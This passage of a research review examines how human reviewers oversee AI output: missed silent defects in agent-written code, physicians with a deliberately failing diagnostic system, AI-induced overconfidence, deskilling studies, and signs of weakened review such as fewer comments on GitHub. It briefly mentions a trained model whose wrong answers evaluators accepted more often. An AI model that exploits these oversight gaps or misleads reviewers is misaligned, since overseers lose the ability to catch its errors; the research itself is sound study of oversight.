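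The feedback between rounds seems to have improved people's checking without making them less confident. Average confidence on the tasks with silent defects went from 4.17 to 4.09, a drop that could be chance. Participants did some extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but recognised 54% of the defects in the second round, up from 31% in the first. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, people seldom get a list of the errors they have just missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

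### How people check and still miss the defect

Participants went beyond the required checks on 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 cases the extra checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised, and fixed two more by other routes.

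In the billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but ignored them. If a member paid £40 and got £40 back, the total should have been zero, but the code gave £40. The supplied example did not reveal this, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed it either. A reviewer who ran both would have some reason to feel careful, but would still not know whether the code handled refunds correctly.

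Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better sign of whether they had caught a silent defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it, and only one of them gave that task the lower rating. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because someone who usually gave a 5 had not necessarily checked more than someone who usually gave a 3. Reviewers may therefore learn more from asking whether they were more careful than usual than from asking whether they are sure.

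However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task. Someone who has just found a bug has a good reason to feel thorough, so catching the defect may explain part of the difference. The same problem affects the time they spent, which averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairs. Participants who fixed a defect also spent more of the task without typing (62% of the time, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good oversight from bad.

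A visible failure may make people more cautious, but a single correct result may then undo much of that caution. When a silent defect came immediately after code that had failed the checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all tasks, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the drop from 50% to 9% suggestive, which seems right.

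### Physicians working with a failing system

The coding agent made separate mistakes in separate tasks. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a whole system breaks down. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

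The researchers then made the advice worse in steps. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

With this advice, physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first stage, fewer than the AI system did alone. In the second and third stages, they did better than the system but worse than unaided physicians. In the last stage, they were right 58% of the time.

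There were only two possible answers, so a physician in the last stage was right only when they rejected the advice. Physicians therefore overruled the system nearly six times in ten on average in that stage, compared with fewer than three times in ten in the first. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Many physicians must have disagreed with the system repeatedly without concluding that it had become less reliable.

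Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the advice. In the last stage, this group was right 52% of the time, which is about chance, while the group that saw the advice first was right 65% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help, because people who have already formed a view should find it easier to recognise bad advice. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

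The first answers from the group that judged first also show how well physicians could do unaided. The accuracy of these answers did not change significantly over the four stages, but the physicians became less confident in them, whereas the programmers had stayed sure of code that was wrong. Across both groups, confidence in the final classification fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust in the AI system fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Physicians' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped clearly by the third stage, but their trust in the system did not drop clearly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned themselves before they questioned the AI.

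Their self-doubt was reasonable for any one recording. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI system is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the physician is wrong in 19.2% of cases (0.20 × 0.96), and only the system is wrong in 3.2% (0.80 × 0.04). When they disagree, the system is therefore right six times out of seven, so it is usually sensible for the physician to give way.

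A run of disagreements can indicate a malfunction. On the same assumptions, the physician and a working system should disagree on about 22% of recordings, or roughly two in ten. They would disagree on six or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so a physician who sees that many should suspect the system. But keeping count is difficult for someone concentrating on the next patient, though easy for software. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction.

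The experiment may make noticing look easier than it is in a clinic. A real fault might affect only some patients, or come and go, and a physician there would be tired and short of time. But a physician in a clinic has more information than a recording provides, and might question the advice because of how the patient looks. The four stages always came in the same order, so the results may partly reflect practice or fatigue.

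### Whether AI makes people overconfident

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a smaller task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers read AI-written assertions, some correct and some faulty, and judged whether each matched the program it described.

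The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the faulty ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. One function returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. Its assertion wrongly required it to keep repeats from the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

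Some assertions came with a plain-English comment. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised the programmers' average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25, but did not improve their accuracy. An incomplete explanation can evidently make reviewers feel better informed without helping them judge.

None of this establishes that AI caused the overconfidence. People overrate their own performance at many things, and the programmers in these experiments did not review human-written code for comparison. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compares people's estimates of their own performance with and without AI. In the second experiment, 452 people answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, some with ChatGPT and some alone, and then estimated how many they had got right. The researchers promised a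 bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Correct answers | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by nearly four points, but the amount by which they overestimated their scores stayed almost the same. It also made little difference to how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A person's right answer had a higher confidence rating than one of their wrong answers about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where chance would be 50%.

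AI changed who overestimated their results. Without it, the weakest performers overestimated the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the researchers' statistical model no longer showed this pattern, and people across the range of performance overestimated. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question and often accepted the reply without checking it.

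Some of the overestimate may come from overrating the tool. In the first experiment, participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 questions, but it solved about 13.7. Someone who copies answers from a system they think is nearly perfect will expect a high score. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would probably answer nearly all the questions correctly, so high estimates would become accurate even if users were no better at judging their own work.

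There is stronger evidence that AI raises confidence when its advice is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and were chosen because the AI model used in the experiments nearly always got them wrong. Participants could answer "I don't know" at any time.

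In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions when no money was at stake, and got 28% right. People who could consult the AI declined 1% and got 10% right. Their average confidence rating was 76, compared with 30 without AI. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined just as rarely.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that, and someone who has found AI reliable on other factual questions has reason to expect a correct answer. The researchers chose questions that would mislead the model, so the results do not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They do show that people's confidence depended heavily on having an answer, even one they could not check.

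In experiments, Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning problems and a chatbot whose advice they varied between correct and confidently wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that, compared with people who worked alone, those who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was correct and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues add that people who consulted the faulty chatbot became more confident.

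### Choosing not to check

Some people knowingly check AI's work less, whether or not that is wise. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that accepting work unread was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another deliberately paid less attention when a task did not deserve the effort, and sometimes watched YouTube while the agent worked.

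Others described lapses they had not noticed at the time. One said that when they were very busy they "might not even realize" they had stopped thinking about the output. Another began checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The same person may skip some checks on purpose and miss others without noticing. Interviews can identify deliberate delegation fairly well, but they are a poor way to count unnoticed lapses, because people can report only the ones they later discovered.

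Programmers often know that they have traded understanding for speed. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of GitHub Copilot, one participant's finished code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored only 5 out of 13 on questions about the codebase and said that Copilot had helped their understanding "just a little bit, not much". *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that people who used a coding agent understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot, and generally rated their understanding lower too. Participants who gave themselves higher ratings also tended to score higher on a test of understanding.

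These results seem to conflict with the programmers' high confidence in defective code because the researchers asked different questions. People appear to answer "How well do you understand this?" more accurately than "Is this right?" Someone can know that they have only skimmed a function and still believe it works, because the agent is usually right and the tests passed. That belief may be reasonable, but it becomes a problem for oversight when the reviewer reports it as the result of a check.

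Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked people whether they believed their answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest of four problems, about 82% of respondents believed their answer was correct and about 69% thought they could prove it, but only 48% of answers were correct. Respondents were less confident in their ability to check the answer than in the answer itself, but overconfident in both. The evidence is weak because the final wave of the survey had only 23 participants and no comparison group, and the questions about belief and proof went only to people who had used ChatGPT on the problem.

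People may also recognise a general problem but not apply it to the work in front of them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated how well they understood specific pieces of code. About half reported no difference in understanding between code they had written and code that AI had generated. In interviews afterwards, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. A reviewer who accepts this could still approve every change, believing each one to be an exception.

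Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether higher stakes make people more careful, which should happen if people are careless only to save effort. They paid participants ten cents for each correct answer, charged them ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and the share of questions they answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%.

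The failure was therefore partly one of willingness. But with the same money at stake, people who could consult the AI still said "I don't know" to only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people who could not. Larger sums might have closed more of the gap. Many participants may also have seen no reason to hesitate, because the AI's answer looked like knowledge.

### Noticing a decline over time

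A reviewer who misses a defect without realising it may never have been able to catch such defects. To show that people fail to notice a loss, researchers would have to follow the same people while their ability to judge fell, and ask them about it along the way. None of these experiments did so. The experiment with physicians came closest, but the AI system got worse while the physicians' own skill held steady.

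Some evidence comes from education. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse when they took an exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. Students at least get an exam mark that can reveal the decline, whereas most people at work never have to do the task without AI.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why such a decline would be hard to notice. People normally learn how good they are from the quality of what they produce. With AI, a novice can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's, so they can no longer learn much about their own ability from the result. Similarly, a driver who has followed a satnav to the right address every day for ten years has had no reason to suspect that they could not find it alone.

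## Whether expertise protects against errors, and whether AI use erodes it

Reviewers' failure to notice their own mistakes would matter less if experience kept those mistakes rare. Experience seems to help, since the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects than the beginners. But experts may lose skill if they leave the work to AI, and trainees who start out with AI may never become experts.

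### How experts respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, appraises the best-known experiment on this question. In that experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

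| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did less than three points better than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but almost 26 points better when it was wrong. A hospital whose AI system is usually right might therefore see little benefit from experience until the system fails. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

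The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Radiologists might trust an AI more if it made fewer errors, but they might also be more careful when responsible for real patients. The figures also compare radiologists' ratings after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not measure how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without suggestions.

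*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm in half of the scans.

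The inexperienced radiologists rated 63% of these harmless spots as certainly healthy without the software, but only 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 cases with the software, up from nine without it. The very experienced radiologists rated 63% as certainly healthy with or without it. With only three radiologists at each level, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to this effect. The software also raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced group found from 69% to 100%, so taking it away from them could do more harm than good.

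Experts may resist a wrong mark on a scan better than a wrong rating because they can look at the marked spot and see whether anything is there. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that clinicians benefit from AI when they can easily check its output like this.

Readers can also check a mark that the AI makes, but nothing prompts them to check for a cancer it misses. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without prompts, and 39% when they worked with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles what happened when prescribing software failed to raise an alert. Many of Kim's radiologists assumed that the software would miss few aneurysms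 and were not very concerned about those it might miss.

Teaching experts about AI does not make them immune to its errors either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. People also defer to other people. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they attributed it to AI or to a human expert.

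Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI advice. Expertise therefore protects patients only if it helps doctors reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, against 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained little because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers did not test this.

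### Lost, unacquired and unused skill

Suppose a translator who has worked from AI drafts for five years does badly on a test without them. The translator may have forgotten vocabulary, which practice could bring back, or may know every word but habitually skim, and would do well after a few days of paying attention. Someone who has used AI drafts since the first week of training may never have learned the vocabulary and would need teaching.

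To show that a skill has decayed, researchers need to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it. They also need to rule out the possibility that people are only making less effort, in which case performance should recover soon after the AI is gone. Researchers can show that AI stops people from learning by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without it.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

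In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients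 before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

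With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. In their own data, AI appears to add about three points to the later unaided rate, but both later rates are below the original one. A loss of skill could explain the drop, and so could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

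When Budzyń and colleagues discuss other possible causes of the decline, they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors, who had practised for an average of almost 28 years, were unlikely to change much in three months. That argument also counts against a real loss of skill. Their own explanation is closer to reduced effort, because they suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

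In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use software to detect growths may shift their attention to exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This is harmless while the software works, but doctors still need to be able to find growths when it fails. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

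Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

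| Doctors | When the later unaided colonoscopies took place | Detection before AI | Later unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | On AI-free days, while AI was in use | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | After the removal of AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | After the removal of AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary and disappears once the AI is gone, which would mean the skill was unused rather than lost.

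However, the Norwegian study could have missed a real loss. The results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall to about 23%. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden any harm from the AI. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

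A Japanese study was closer to the Polish one because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were good at finding adenomas before AI arrived. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

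These studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find growths after using AI for months or even a few years. But none had a comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a small loss.

### Developers learning a new library

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

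Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to PPC Land, the developers without AI ran into three times as many errors as those with AI, including errors specific to Trio that the quiz covered. They may have learned to recognise these errors by having to fix them themselves. If so, using AI removes some of the practice that future overseers need most.

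How developers used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. PPC Land describes a group who had it write the code, then checked that they understood the result, and scored 86%, well above the average for people without AI. But developers chose their own approach and these subgroups were small, so the best scorers may have been more able or more curious. Sankaranarayanan's experiment is better evidence that the approach itself makes a difference, because it randomly assigned some novices to explain AI-written code.

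The blogger Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that the study proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The study does not prove this, since the AI group was no slower and had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The developers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment also cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after another week with the library. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might explain more clearly or leave even less for the developer to work out.

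### Essays with ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. The participants stayed in three groups of 18 for three sessions, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one with no help. The researchers reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them.

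Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written alone now used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the earlier differences. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt".

In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants to detect the effects it tested for. They also object that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. Weaker connectivity could reflect a change in strategy or lower motivation. Participants who used a search engine quoted from their essays about as well as those who had no help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any tool builds up cognitive debt.

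Most of the results describe people while they were using ChatGPT. Someone who pastes in a paragraph has less reason to remember it, so the poor quotations are evidence of lower effort. Only the fourth session could show a lasting effect, and its evidence is weak. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. Nobody measured how well the participants wrote unaided before the study began, so the study cannot show that the ChatGPT users' writing got worse.

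### How the loss could compound

Making less effort for a few months may do an expert no lasting harm, but it can keep a learner from ever acquiring the skill. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of the same material. Other things also changed for students in those years, so ChatGPT may not account for the whole decline.

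Most of the people who will review AI's work in ten years are now students or junior staff. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software development. AI takes over the simple bug fixes and routine features that companies used to give new graduates, so companies hire fewer of them. The graduates they do hire learn less because they work with AI from the start. Companies will then have fewer capable senior developers just as they need more people to check AI's work.

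The loss could grow with each generation because people learn from their predecessors. Suppose senior reviewers catch 80% of defects. Their trainees learn to catch nine-tenths as many (72%) and gain another eight points from their own practice, which brings them to 80% too. If AI halves what they gain from practice, they reach only 76%, and a study of that generation would find a loss of only four points. Their own trainees, starting from that lower level, would reach about 72%, and over later generations the share of defects caught would eventually settle at 40%.

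Trainees also learn from finished work. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 errors, good review left errors in 1% of approved items and weak review in 3.6%. A trainee who studies the approved items as models will learn some of those errors as correct practice. Trainees may also find it harder to get answers about the work. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which presents a mathematical model, defines cognitive debt as AI-assisted output that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct. A new developer may inherit years of such code from colleagues who cannot explain it.

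AI could also explain mistakes to trainees more patiently than a busy senior colleague does, and in the example above, this better teaching could make up for the lost practice. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of learning less because they used AI.

Nobody has followed reviewers who trained with AI and then tested the people they went on to train, so there is no direct evidence yet that the loss of skill compounds from one generation of reviewers to the next. Some studies cover parts of this process. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites, in which those who relied more on AI learned less, though this may be because struggling students turned to AI more often. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri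 and colleagues, who propose a cycle in which delegating to AI weakens people's ability to work alone, which leads them to delegate more, but a survey cannot establish whether the delegation or the weaker ability comes first.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data cannot settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, and experiments measure unaided ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Even with such a study, the effect on senior reviewers would take years to measure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a developer who started work in 2025 will not take on senior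 design work until 2030 to 2035.

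## What the outward signs of weakened oversight show

Organisations that already rely on AI cannot wait years to learn whether their reviewers still catch errors, so they have to start with what they can observe now. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with experts in security, intelligence and AI safety. They concluded that as AI agents prove useful, the people who run them review output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. They argue that detecting this requires someone to watch how people respond to the agents.

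Six changes are fairly easy to see. Each could have an innocent explanation, but a further fact about each would help to decide whether oversight has weakened.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Fact that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | The items are simpler, or someone has already done part of the check | Whether reviewers still catch known errors at the new speed |
| Reviewers comment less | The work has fewer faults worth mentioning | How many faults emerge later in work that drew no comment |
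| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The AI has improved, or people correct it before the approval stage | The error rate in a rechecked sample of approved items |
| People ask fewer substantive questions | They now get good answers from AI | Whether those answers are right |
| People cannot explain work they approved | They have forgotten the details, or a colleague knows them | Whether anyone responsible could explain it at the time |
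| Outsiders find errors | The organisation produces more work, or more people examine it | The number of errors per item, and whether anyone checked for them |

One sign alone is usually weak evidence. Suppose 30% of teams have weak oversight, and reviewers start spending less time on each review in 80% of those teams but also in 50% of teams with sound oversight. A team where review time has fallen then has a 41% chance of weak oversight, up from 30%. If comments also drop, that may add little evidence, because reviewers who spend less time usually write less.

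### How long a review takes

A very short review rules out some kinds of checking. If a lawyer needs five minutes to look up a cited case and read the relevant passage, ten minutes is not enough to confirm the 30 citations in a brief, though it may be plenty if a colleague confirmed them the day before. A long review is less informative, because the reviewer may have left the document open while doing something else, or read carefully and missed the fault. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used their full three minutes and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model.

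The best-known figure for rapid approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to confirm that the person was male. The magazine also reported that the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

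If the officer's account is accurate and nobody else checked, the review could reveal that the system had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. If an analyst had already spent hours on the file, 20 seconds might be the time a commander took to sign it. The 20-second figure is disputed testimony about how long one step took, so it cannot establish what happened before that step. That would require the files themselves, with a record of who examined what, and these are not public.

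### When nearly everything gets approved

Approval counts cannot distinguish weak review from better AI, and they can also mislead when people change how they supervise. According to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals, experienced Claude Code users have every action approved automatically in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than beginners do.

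A user who lets an agent take 60 steps without asking permission and stops it twice has approved the other 58 by default. A log of permission requests would show no refusals. To find out whether this user supervises well, someone would have to examine both the interruptions and the steps the user let pass, to see whether the user stepped in when something was going wrong.

Agents also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to request clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These requests give the user a reason to look at the work, but only when the agent has detected that something is unclear. They don't protect against an unnoticed defect in a step the agent takes without asking.

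### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield present the largest public analysis of these signs in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, to support their proposal for independent audits of understanding. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. The projects are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's proposed changes. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

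Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of 183%. The rise was 202% for those with detected AI use and 132% for the rest. By the end of this period, 17% of submitted changes had traces of AI use. The true share is certainly higher, because many AI tools leave no trace.

The table separates out 42 high-volume accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. These accounts use automation to submit changes, but the researchers did not establish whether they use AI.

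| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rate for ordinary changes without detected AI use held steady at about 80%, while the rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight points lower. That gap depends on the averaging method. The figures in the table count every change equally, so projects that accept many changes dominate the average. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the projects' own review rates, giving more weight to projects with more core contributors. By that method, the June rates were 78.2% without detected AI use and 78.1% with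 it.

To see how this happens, suppose a project with ten core contributors reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written changes, and a project with two core contributors reviews 50 of its 100. The review rate across all 200 changes is 65%, but it rises to 75% when each project is weighted by its number of core contributors. The missing reviews therefore seem to be concentrated in projects that accept many AI-written changes for their size. The weighted figure is the better guide to whether developers generally treat AI-written code differently, while the unweighted figure is more useful for estimating how much code nobody has read.

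The high-volume accounts also affect that total, because their share of accepted changes rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups, people reviewed 76% of accepted changes in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026, based on the sum of the study's monthly counts. Part of this decline comes from projects that joined the sample later. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026.

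Reviewers also wrote less about the code they did review. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% of the same level for changes with it. The figures were 52% and 36% in 332 projects that were active in every quarter, so new projects do not explain the drop.

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by almost two thirds, from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and also drew 1.1 comments.

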